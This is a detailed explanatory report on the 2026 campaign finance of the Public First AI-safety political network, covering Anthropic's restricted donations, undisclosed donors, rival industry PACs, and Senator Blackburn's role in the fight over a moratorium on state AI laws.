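The three super PACs' own totals for September 30 add up to $34.1 million. But that sum counts about $4.35 million twice, once when donors gave it to Public First and again when Public First passed it to the other two. Of the remaining $29.7 million, about $24 million came from the nonprofit.

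The $80 million claim could well be true. The nonprofit had other uses for its money, including issue ads, lobbying and state races, and it could not spend Anthropic's $20 million on election ads. It also had a tax reason not to send everything to super PACs. The $24 million is about 30% of $80 million. But outsiders cannot confirm the $80 million from FEC filings, and the nonprofit's 2026 tax return is not due until 2027.

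By the group's own figures, Anthropic's one gift made up at most a quarter of the network's total at the end of June. Counting only the company's own money, then, the network was not "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic", as Citation Needed describes it. The description fits the Public First super PAC better, if donations from Anthropic's employees are included.

The super PACs kept little cash on hand and got more from the nonprofit as they needed it. Defending Our Values PAC (2026) reported to the FEC that it began the year with less than $24,000 and by June 3 had taken in $5.3 million and spent $4.9 million. At the end of September, the three super PACs together held $1.8 million.

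Anyone who read only the super PACs' filings would have badly underestimated the network's money. Leading the Future reported about $51 million in cash at the end of March, about 18 times as much as the three Public First super PACs held. If Carson's figure was right, the two sides' main organizations had about the same amount. The group probably kept announcing its totals partly to reassure nervous candidates, who could not see its reserves in the filings.

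The network stayed behind the industry in total fundraising. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. In July, after the second-quarter filings, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) still described the safety groups as far behind the industry.

### Could they win with less money?

Carson answered that voters already agreed with them. He said he would rather have $50 million and 85% of public opinion than $100 million and 15%, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. His percentages were rhetorical, but a 2025 Gallup poll came close to the higher one, finding that 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development. The Pew Research Center found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI.

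Carson did not think the network had to match every dollar. He wanted politicians to stop fearing that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep" if they talked about regulating AI.

About a week after the launch, the blogger danieleth made the fullest early argument for this view in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. He had expected the AI industry to come close to political dominance, as cryptocurrency companies had. He noted that the ads in such a campaign discuss subjects such as health care or inflation and do not mention the industry's own issue.

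When all the money is on one side, a politician has to choose between donors and voters. With large donors on both sides, danieleth argued, the politician can side with the voters and still have financial support. He also expected Public First to get more for each dollar, for several reasons:

- **Early money matters most.** The first ads in a primary tell voters who a candidate is. Later ads have to change the minds of people who already know, which is harder.
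- **The fight draws attention to AI.** Two rival super PACs make a good news story. If more people vote on AI, politicians have more reason to do what the public wants.
- **Its agenda is narrower.** Leading the Future might also have to fight over data centers and energy, while Public First could stay out.
- **It was a surprise.** Politicians already knew that AI companies could spend heavily. They had less reason to expect a well-funded opponent.

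There was a good case on the other side. NOTUS pointed out that Fairshake's cryptocurrency super PACs had helped defeat opponents and had also backed Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, two Democrats who won Senate seats and then voted for a major cryptocurrency bill. The AI industry also already had White House support, so stopping new federal rules might be enough for it.

Carson's comparison of $50 million with $100 million also left out much of the opposing money, since Meta was putting at least $65 million into its own super PACs, mainly for state races. Bores told NOTUS that for the industry's donors, $100 million was like a venture capital investment that might return trillions. If he was right, those donors could afford to spend far more whenever they thought they were losing.

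Public opinion was also less useful than one would expect from Carson's percentages. People can tell a pollster they want AI regulation and still vote based on the cost of living. If an industry super PAC attacks a candidate over immigration, the candidate's popular position on AI helps only if voters hear about it, which takes money.

The part of the argument about politicians is more convincing. Public First could change politicians' calculations with less money than its opponents had, but only if politicians believed it would help them if the industry attacked. In June, Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Independent expenditures supporting 13 federal candidates were limited evidence for such a broad promise.

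The network also concentrated its spending on one race, which goes against danieleth's point about early ads. Of the $26.4 million that the two party PACs had spent by December 1, 57% went to the Bores race, where the last few million dollars must have bought much less than the first. That is hard to defend as a way to win seats, but it made more sense as a way to show other politicians that Carson meant his promise, because Bores was the first candidate Leading the Future had chosen to attack.

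## Anthropic's $40 million and the limits placed on its use

The value of Carson's promise to protect candidates depended on how much politicians thought his network could spend. For two months in early 2026, much of that belief rested on a $20 million gift from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. News reports treated the gift as election money. In April, Anthropic revealed that it had forbidden Public First Action to use the money to influence federal elections. It gave another $20 million in July, this time announcing the restriction with the gift.

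### The February gift

People expected Anthropic to give money before it did. In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* pointed out that Anthropic came under the ban on political contributions by federal contractors, because the Defense Department had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million that July. The article said the company could get around the ban by giving through Carson's nonprofit. Neither Carson nor a spokesperson would promise to refuse Anthropic's money.

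Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that a contractor would break the law if it gave money to a nonprofit and earmarked it for a super PAC. But he said the FEC tended to ignore such indirect gifts. Even direct violations bring small fines. The FEC fined one contractor, the Hamilton Company, $56,000 over a $300,000 donation to a super PAC. The larger risk for a contractor is probably to its reputation with the agencies that buy from it. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* makes this point when it advises companies not to test the limits.

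Anthropic (2026) announced the gift on February 12 without mentioning a restriction. It wrote that Public First Action would "support public education about AI" and promote safeguards, which is consistent with a gift for education only. But it also complained that "vast resources" had gone to opposing political organizations, and it presented Public First Action as filling the gap. The best known of those organizations was Leading the Future, so a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic was funding its own super PAC. Public First Action encouraged that conclusion by launching the ads for Blackburn and Ricketts the same day, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*.

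Rozen's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates". The headline of Birnbaum's Bloomberg story called the gift a pledge to candidates. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a committee "backed by Anthropic" was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores.

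### How the restriction became public

Transformer corrected the story in April in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, after asking Anthropic whether the gift complied with the contractor ban. A spokesperson replied that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed this before, although many outlets, including Transformer, had assumed the opposite. Either could have corrected the mistake with a short statement, but Public First Action had a good reason not to, since the mistake made it look stronger. There is no evidence that the two planned the confusion.

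The evidence for the restriction consists of statements by Anthropic and the Public First side. A spokesman for the latter confirmed the restriction to CNBC in July. Outsiders can't check it against FEC filings because those name only the nonprofit as the donor.

On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced the second $20 million donation and said that neither donation could be used to "influence the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office". The April statement had mentioned only federal elections. Perhaps the first donation always had the broader terms and the spokesperson answered only what Transformer had asked, or perhaps Anthropic tightened the terms later. The contractor ban can't fully explain the broader restriction, because the ban doesn't cover state and local elections.

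By then it was also unclear how long Anthropic would remain a contractor. The company wanted a say in how the military used Claude, but the Defense Department wanted to decide that for itself. In February, President Trump ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's products over six months, and the department labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*. The court fight gave Anthropic more reason than most companies had to avoid any risk of a campaign finance violation.

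### How restricted money can free other money

A restriction like Anthropic's applies only to the company's own money. The nonprofit can use that money for education and move other donors' money into campaigns, so the restriction doesn't control its total election spending.

Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million from donors who set no conditions, and it wants to spend as much as possible on elections. Under a common reading of the tax rules, at most half of its spending can go to elections. It can then spend $15 million on elections and has to spend the other $15 million on education and lobbying.

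A company now gives the nonprofit $20 million for education only. The nonprofit uses $15 million of the gift to pay for the education it had already planned, which frees all $30 million of the other donors' money. It can now spend $25 million on elections, $10 million more than before, without using any of the company's money for a campaign ad. It can't spend all $30 million on elections, because that would be 60% of its $50 million budget.

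| In millions of dollars | No gift | $20 million for education only | $20 million with no conditions | $40 million for education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 30 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Money that donors allow for elections | 30 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Half of the budget | 15 | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| Most it can spend on elections | 15 | 25 | 25 | 30 |

The nonprofit can spend on elections no more than the money donors allow for that purpose or half its total budget, whichever is smaller. The restriction on a $20 million gift does not change that maximum, because the nonprofit would have to spend $25 million, half its budget, on other things anyway, and the company's money can cover most of that. The restriction lowers the maximum only when unrestricted money is less than half the budget. A second restricted gift of $20 million would raise the maximum by only $5 million, because the nonprofit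 would then be spending all its unrestricted money on elections.

The example holds only if the nonprofit wants to spend the maximum on elections. If it added the whole gift to its education program and kept its election plans the same, the gift would free no money for elections. The nonprofit also has to spend the education money, because the tax test is based on its activities and unspent money does not count.

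Public First Action said it had raised at least $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic gave $20 million of that, and no more than about $6 million went straight to the super PACs, which leaves the nonprofit with at least $54 million from other donors. It gave the super PACs about $24 million through September. By this rough estimate, if the nonprofit spent everything it raised, it could have made those payments without Anthropic's money and kept them just under half of its spending.

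But the nonprofit also spent money on state races, which counts toward the same limit. With Anthropic's $40 million included, half of the budget rises from $27 million to $47 million. So the two gifts may not have paid for any more federal election ads, but they meant Public First Action could spend much more on elections under the tax rules.

### Where the law is unsettled

The one-half limit is only a rule of thumb. The tax code requires a 501(c)(4) to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, and the Treasury reads that as "primarily", according to Steptoe's *The State of Play for 501(c)(4)s*. The IRS has indicated in the past that political work should not exceed 50% of a group's activities, but it has never set a firm number. At a 2013 hearing, Representative Charles Rangel asked Steven Miller, who had been acting head of the IRS, whether a group could go up to 49%. "We've never been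 that precise," Miller answered, as quoted in Bond Case Briefs' *EO Training Materials Suggest 51 Percent Threshold for Social Welfare Activity* (2014). A cautious lawyer might advise a nonprofit to stop at 40%. That would lower the maximum in the example from $15 million to $12 million before the gift, and from $25 million to $20 million after it.

It is also unclear which ads count as political. In the spring, Public First Action ran ads saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him and urge him to stand strong on AI safeguards. Many viewers would have taken these for campaign ads, but Transformer noted that the IRS would not necessarily treat such issue ads as political. Restricted money could perhaps pay for them, though nobody has shown that Anthropic's did.

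The IRS sometimes takes that view too. In *Determination Letter 202022009* (2020), it refused 501(c)(4) status to a group that had praised one Senate candidate and criticized another in the months before a primary. The agency found that many of the group's messages were timed to the election and were not connected to an upcoming legislative vote. It counted about 60% of the group's direct spending as campaigning. Gottheimer's ad was more plausibly about policy, since he was in Congress and could vote on AI bills.

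The test the IRS uses for such decisions may not survive. In *Freedom Path v. IRS* (2025), a federal court questioned whether the test is too vague to be constitutional, according to BakerHostetler's *Courts Revisit the Rules for Section 501(c)(4) Political Activity and Exempt Status*. Anthropic's restriction is a donor's condition, separate from the tax rules, and could be stricter or looser than the IRS's test, depending on how the parties define influencing an election.

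The contractor ban also has gaps. A gift that the donor has limited to education seems to fall outside its wording. It is less clear whether the ban covers a contractor's unrestricted gift to a nonprofit that later funds a super PAC. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban in a case about individual contractors, but LexBlog noted that the court did not decide whether the ban could constitutionally apply to super PACs or to PACs formed by advocacy groups. Pillsbury's *D.C. Circuit Upholds 44-Year-Old Ban* advised contractors to assume that they could not give to super PACs until the FEC or a court said otherwise. The restriction on Anthropic's gift kept the company from becoming the test case for how far the ban reaches.

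### What Anthropic asked for

In February, Anthropic listed priorities close to Public First Action's on transparency, preemption and chip exports. Anthropic was more specific about safeguards, and wanted regulation to focus on the most serious near-term dangers, which it identified as biological weapons and cyberattacks that use AI.

By July Anthropic was asking for more than transparency, which it called "insufficient" on its own because AI was advancing so fast. It cited its Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. It wanted governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and slow or block the release of models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. Developers would have to test such models, publish the results, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. Anthropic also wanted tighter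 controls on chipmaking equipment and action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its model on another model's output.

Critics say these policies suit Anthropic's business. Earle (2026) reported in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers saw the safety campaign as an attempt to freeze out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a researcher and former diplomat, told the paper that a company gains from regulation that holds back its rivals. Anthropic already employs people to test and secure its models, so a law requiring this work would probably cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing.

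Anthropic had addressed this charge in February, when it wrote that good regulation "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It argued that AI developers have a responsibility to serve the public as well as themselves, and that transparency rules should apply only to the makers of the most powerful models.

That exemption addresses the concern about small startups well, and the largest competitors, such as OpenAI and Google, can easily afford to comply. The critics have a stronger case on chip exports and distillation, where the policies would hold back Chinese competitors and protect Anthropic's product. Their case is weaker on the power to block a model's release, because Anthropic makes some of the most capable models and would be among the first companies to face it. Anthropic could sincerely want all of these rules and still profit from some of them.

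### What the mistake did for Public First

Because people believed Anthropic was paying for campaigns, Public First looked able to compete with Leading the Future, and its network got some of the benefit of a large election fund without having to spend one. Transformer argued that this belief probably attracted other donors and made it less risky for politicians to support regulation. Anthropic was growing quickly, so people also assumed it could give many millions more. CIO Insider attributed the increase in the group's fundraising goal to Anthropic's gift.

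When the restriction became public, the three super PACs had reported only $3.48 million in spending, and FEC records showed just one $50,000 payment from the nonprofit to them. A spokesperson would not say how much of the nonprofit's money could go to elections. Transformer concluded that the group might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger".

This turned out to be too pessimistic. The group's $20 million surge in late June came more than two months after the restriction became public, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first donation. By December 1 the two party super PACs had spent $26.4 million. Donors evidently didn't need to think that Anthropic was paying for the ads. The mistake probably mattered most between February and April, when the network had done little spending of its own.

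Some accounts still get the gifts wrong. In September, Earle wrote that Anthropic had put $40 million into "the super PAC Public First Action", but Public First Action is a nonprofit. Campaign Legal Center names Anthropic among the AI companies and investors that gave more than $180 million "in an open effort to elect candidates". Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page in its campaign finance tracker, lists the $40 million as donations to "AI-related political spending organizations". That is accurate, since Public First Action spends on politics, but the page doesn't mention the restriction that Transformer itself uncovered. Sledge reported the restriction in an article on AI money in the midterms.

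If the group's totals are right, Anthropic's $40 million was at most 40% of what it had raised by late July, so Citation Needed's description of the network as funded mainly by Anthropic is still wrong after the second gift. But as the worked example shows, the gifts could have helped the network spend more on elections, even though Anthropic's own money was spent on other things.

### AnthroPAC

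Anthropic also has a small committee, AnthroPAC, that gives directly to candidates. The company registered it on April 3, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). It is a traditional corporate PAC like those of Google and Microsoft, overseen by a bipartisan board and funded by voluntary employee donations of up to $5,000 a year each. The contractor ban permits such PACs, and the company may pay to set up and run one under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). Chief executive Dario Amodei also personally gave to the Public First super PAC.

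AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 by October 14, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026). By December 1 its reported gifts to candidates came to $198,250, with $104,000 going to 43 Republicans and $94,250 to 38 Democrats. It also gave $15,000 to each of the four party committees that work on House and Senate races.

AnthroPAC's choice of recipients suggests that it wanted access to lawmakers more than it wanted to change who won. They included Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat. Others, such as Senators Chuck Schumer and Adam Schiff, were not up for election in 2026. The Public First network also supported four of the Republican recipients: Tom Cotton, Kevin Hern, Ashley Moody and Pete Ricketts. AnthroPAC gave nothing to Bores, on whom the network spent more than on everyone else combined.

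## The donors Public First Action did not name

Anthropic had ruled out the use of its money in campaigns, so the money for the Public First network's election ads had to come from other donors. By September 30, 2026, the network's three super PACs had received about $4.3 million from named individuals and $24.3 million from the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not disclose where it got that money.

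### How Transformer inferred that there were other donors

In April, soon after the super PACs filed their first-quarter reports, Transformer argued that Public First Action had donors who had not come forward. The reports showed that the nonprofit had sent the super PACs at least $5.5 million. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, whose $20 million could not be used for election work, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors.

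Citation Needed lists six payments from the nonprofit between February 17 and February 24, 2026. They range from $350,000 to $1.5 million and add up to exactly $5.5 million. An earlier payment of $50,000, on December 24, 2025, brings the total to $5.55 million.

The inference assumes that the nonprofit followed Anthropic's condition, which outsiders cannot check. But the nonprofit had no obvious need to break the condition, since about $30 million of the nearly $50 million that Carson claimed in February would have come from other sources. The group's spokesperson did not tell Transformer whether Carson was counting the nonprofit's money or the super PACs', but the super PACs had raised far too little to account for that total.

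Very little can be inferred from this about who the donors were. One person or several hundred could have supplied the whole $5.5 million. Some donors may also have given openly to the super PACs. Some may work for Anthropic, since the restriction applied only to the company's own gift.

### The transfers after April

Over the next six months, the nonprofit gave the super PACs more than three times as much as it had given them before. Axios reported that the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million in the second quarter to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic super PAC, which was then spending heavily to help Alex Bores.

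| Recipient, in millions of dollars | Through March 31, 2026 | April to September 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Democratic) | 2.65 | 12.75 | 15.4 |
| Defending Our Values PAC (Republican) | 1.9 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Public First (bipartisan) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| All three | 5.55 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

The totals match those in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists the nonprofit twice among the Democratic PAC's donors, as "Public First Action Inc" and "Public First Action," because the filings use both names. A reader who counts only the top entry will miss $2.65 million.

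Transformer's reasoning applies to the whole $24.3 million, because Anthropic also restricted its second gift. If the group's fundraising claims are right, that sum is less than half of what unnamed donors had given the nonprofit by the end of June.

The filings reveal little about who gave the group $20 million in ten days at the end of June. None of it came from Anthropic, according to the person who spoke to Axios. The Public First super PAC itemized only one gift in those ten days, for $5,000. The two party super PACs can't account for much of the rest, since individuals had given them only about $400,000 by the end of September. Nearly all of the $20 million therefore has no publicly known source, and it could have come from a handful of people or from many.

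### The donors who gave in their own names

Transformer's tracker lists 16 people who gave directly to the three super PACs. These are the ones who gave at least $10,000 in total:

| Donor | Employer | Total | Recipients and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $1,005,000 | Public First, nearly all on June 8, 2026; $5,000 to the Republican PAC |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 | Public First, May 4, 2026 |
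| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 | $400,000 to Public First, June 8, 2026; $100,000 to each party's PAC |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 | Public First, first quarter of 2026 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 | Public First, June 11, 2026 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 | Public First, June 10, 2026 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 | Public First, June 10, 2026 |
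| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | $100,000 | $50,000 to each party's PAC, by September 30, 2026 |
| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 | Democratic PAC, by September 30, 2026 |
| Steven Adler | Clear-Eyed AI | $10,000 | Democratic PAC, by September 30, 2026 |

Lofgren, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, gave slightly more than Amodei, its chief executive, who was the subject of most news coverage. Transformer's tracker lists $999,900 from Lofgren to Public First. The Public First super PAC's second-quarter report lists the same amount for his June 8 gift but a total of $1 million for the year, so he must have given $100 earlier.

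The filing shows that five Anthropic employees besides Amodei gave Public First $2,154,900 during the quarter. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, found published totals for these gifts ranging from $1.26 million to $2.2 million. Its own count of $2,149,900 missed a $5,000 gift from Adam Jermyn, a research scientist.

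The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) correctly reported the number of employees but attributed $5,000 to OpenAI that came from one of its employees, Dillon Bowen. Filings must list a donor's employer, which a reader can easily mistake for the donor.

Amodei and his five colleagues gave about $3.4 million to the three super PACs combined, or 78% of the disclosed donations from individuals. They probably own Anthropic stock, so a critic could reasonably count their donations as industry money. But the list of named donors is too short to support strong conclusions about the unnamed ones, who may also differ a good deal from people willing to be named in a filing.

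The nonprofit's transfers and the individuals' gifts total about $28.7 million, about $1 million less than the super PACs reported raising. Vendor refunds probably account for part of the difference. Jobs and Democracy PAC has said that one vendor fully refunded a digital ad purchase and that the PAC reported the refund among its receipts.

### Names that came after the vote

Even the donors who gave openly were often unknown to voters until after the election. Amodei gave Public First his $1 million on May 4. Between June 8 and June 11, Lofgren, Leike, Kravec, Joseph and Woolverton gave it another $2.4 million. On June 12, Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. It did not report any of these donors until July 15, about three weeks after New York's June 23 primary.

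Jobs and Democracy PAC filed a report before the primary, but a pre-primary report covers only money received up to the twentieth day before the vote, which was June 3. A New Yorker who checked the filings on primary day could have found the PAC's ad spending, but not the names of the five people whose money had reached it 11 days earlier.

Much the same thing happened in Texas and North Carolina, which held primaries on March 3. The nonprofit sent its $5.5 million to the super PACs in the two weeks before that date, too late for a pre-primary report. FEC records showed only the $50,000 payment from December until mid-April, so voters could not see the $5.5 million there before the primaries. The network may not have chosen the dates to delay disclosure, since campaigns need most of their money just before a vote.

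The ads gave few clues about the donors. Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that both AI networks often ran ads that did not mention AI. The Public First network's included ads for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, both in Texas. A Texan who looked up Defending Our Values PAC could have learned that most of its money came from Public First Action, but could not have traced the money any further.

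### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future discloses more about its donors because it raises its election money directly from people and companies it has to name. In the first quarter of 2026 it took in $25 million, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders, according to Axios. Koltai put the network's total at $125 million in early November and attributed it to the firm and its founders, along with Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna.

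The industry network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, that keeps its donors secret. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the nonprofit would run a multimillion-dollar issue-ad campaign for federal regulation of AI instead of state regulation. Leading the Future funds Build American AI, and Transformer wrote that it almost certainly had other donors.

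Public First Action takes money from unnamed donors and gives it to super PACs that help elect candidates, while Leading the Future gives money from named donors to a nonprofit that mostly promotes policies. In April, Transformer found that Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit funding super PACs this way, though Transformer expected Innovation Council Action, a group close to the Trump administration, to start a super PAC too.

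Secrecy can also do harm outside elections. In May, Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) attacked Build American AI, citing a WIRED investigation by Taylor Lorenz. According to the advocacy group, the nonprofit had used vendors to win over "left-of-center" influencers and to spread industry arguments on TikTok and Instagram in ads that viewers could not recognize as ads. Public First Action at least puts its name on its issue ads. The press release's title is imprecise about the funding, because Leading the Future's publicly known donors include leaders of OpenAI and Palantir but not the companies themselves.

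The distinction between personal and corporate giving is convenient for the companies. Brockman and his wife say they give in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms while its president is among the biggest spenders on them. Amodei's smaller gift creates a similar distance between Anthropic and its chief executive.

Leading the Future also received $100,000 from Perplexity, a federal contractor, through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI. Whether that is legal probably depends on how separate the two are. The gift appeared in a filing, where a journalist could find it and ask about it. If a contractor had given the same amount to Public First Action, nobody outside the group would have known.

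### The charge of hypocrisy

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, so Transformer found its silence about donors ironic. The publication added that many of the super PACs' named donors came from the effective altruism and AI safety communities, which highly value openness.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a matter of general policy. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said it was promoting the public's call for safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy." His statement doesn't explain why the donors should be anonymous, though it may be a good reason to give to the group. Voters who hear it might well ask who is funding Public First Action.

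Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley and the largest named donor at the time, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard." He said he had given to the super PAC to counteract the AI industry's political spending. The practice is common, but that is a weak defense against Transformer's accusation that the group was inconsistent. AI companies could also have called it standard to keep their safety tests private before states began to require disclosure.

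Transformer's own article offers a better defense, which is that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes. Information about an AI model helps the public judge whether it is dangerous, while information about donors helps prevent corruption and shows voters who is trying to influence them. A group that works on AI risk has no particular duty to clean up campaign finance. Still, both kinds of transparency let outsiders check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust.

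Public First Action presents its network as a broad public response to the industry, while critics call it a vehicle for Anthropic. A donor list could do much to settle the dispute. The critics would be largely right if most of the unnamed money came from Anthropic's employees and investors, whatever restriction the company had put on its own gifts, and largely wrong if most of it came from people with no stake in an AI company.

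Fear of retaliation is a more serious reason for secrecy, especially for people who work in AI. It can't apply to everyone, because employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave to the super PACs under their own names. The group could protect any donors who do fear it by asking each donor for permission to publish their name, as many charities do. The group also can't object that it would be giving up secrecy alone, because its main opponent already names the people who fund its election work.

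Some donors may have given to the nonprofit for reasons other than secrecy. It can spend a gift on lobbying, issue ads or state races as well as federal campaigns, so a person who trusted Carson and Stewart to decide had good reason to give there. But a donor who cared mainly about federal elections could have given to the Public First super PAC, which accepted gifts of any size, and the nonprofit could have referred such donors to it.

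### Complaints to the FEC

No formal complaint about Public First Action's donors is known, and the transfers appear to be legal. The FEC did send Jobs and Democracy PAC a letter in July about late 48-hour reports of its ad spending, but such letters are routine and this one did not concern donors. In the PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), the treasurer did not dispute that the reports were late and said that the PAC had new procedures for its staff and vendors. He blamed two other discrepancies on the FEC's filing software.

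Leading the Future's affiliates face a more serious accusation. On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint alleging that American Mission and Think Big, the network's Republican and Democratic super PACs, paid for goods and services through shell companies to hide how they were spending their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*).

Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports a complaint alleging that each PAC sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations. The payments totaled over $10 million in the first months of 2026. Both corporations registered on the same day and listed mail centers as their official locations. If the allegation is true, voters can learn who funds Leading the Future but not which consultants and ad makers it hires. In the Public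 First network, the missing information is mainly about donors.

Transformer also noted a watchdog's concern about possible coordination between Bores's campaign and DREAM NYC, a super PAC outside the network.

### Proposals for reform

In its September 2026 report on the AI industry's political spending, Campaign Legal Center called for stronger disclosure rules to make money easier to trace and better enforcement of the rule that outside groups must operate independently of candidates and parties. Its most ambitious proposal was to overturn the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend unlimited amounts on elections.

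Only the disclosure proposal addresses the kind of secrecy Public First Action relies on, and it doesn't require the Supreme Court to reverse a ruling. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, points out that the justices voted 8 to 1 in *Citizens United* that the government may require political spenders to name their donors. The center supports the DISCLOSE Act and the Honest Ads Act, which would require every group that spends on federal campaigns to name its major donors and would extend campaign finance rules to online political ads.

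Recent versions of the DISCLOSE Act also count a nonprofit's transfers to a super PAC as campaign spending. Under such a law, Public First Action would probably have had to name the large donors behind its $24.3 million. Anthropic, the company named in most of the headlines, might not have been on that list, because the bill exempts donors who forbid the use of their money in campaigns.

The bills would do less about Build American AI because they may not cover influencer posts that promote a policy without naming a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's most ambitious proposal would affect both sides. It could stop Andreessen Horowitz from giving tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, and Amodei and Lofgren from giving $1 million each to Public First.

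## Marsha Blackburn and the conservative allies of AI regulation

Public First could raise money from people who feared advanced AI, but to be bipartisan it also needed Republicans with their own reasons to regulate the industry. Its nonprofit's first ad praised one such Republican, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. She had worked for years on children's online safety and on protecting Nashville's musicians from copying, and through that work she had come to distrust technology companies well before AI safety groups had money for ads.

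### The deal she made and dropped

Blackburn was one of four Republican senators who openly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the start of the Senate's budget debate in 2025, according to Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Her state, Tennessee, stood to lose its ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects musicians' voices and likenesses from AI imitation.

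On June 29 she agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate. It would have shortened the freeze to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. But the exemptions covered only laws that did not impose a "disproportionate burden." ARI warned that this loophole left even the ELVIS Act exposed to the freeze, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The industry association TechNet and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick welcomed the deal.

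Blackburn abandoned the provision within a day, saying in a statement quoted by CFO Dive that it "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. On the Senate floor, she listed bills on privacy and deepfakes that Congress had failed to pass and said the states had acted instead. The amendment passed 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

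The Senate was much less opposed to preemption than that vote suggests. Cruz himself voted for the amendment after his compromise with Blackburn collapsed, and dropping the moratorium made it easier for some conservatives to support the president's tax bill. The real contest was over the compromise, which Cruz said could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

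Cruz had an interest in blaming one colleague, but the claim is plausible. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus and all four Republican critics had voted to remove the moratorium, the amendment would have passed 51 to 49. Without Blackburn, it would have failed on a 50-50 tie. The groups that attacked the compromise may therefore have needed to persuade only one senator.

### Her two main bills

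Blackburn wrote the Kids Online Safety Act with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Its central provision, a "duty of care," would require online platforms to take reasonable care that features designed to keep minors online do not harm them. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in 2024, and the current version has 75 cosponsors, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

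The House has been the obstacle. In June 2026 it voted 267 to 117 for a package that included a version of the bill without the duty of care, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Blackburn and Blumenthal called the package "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in a statement from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026). A Senate committee approved the two senators' version by voice vote in August.

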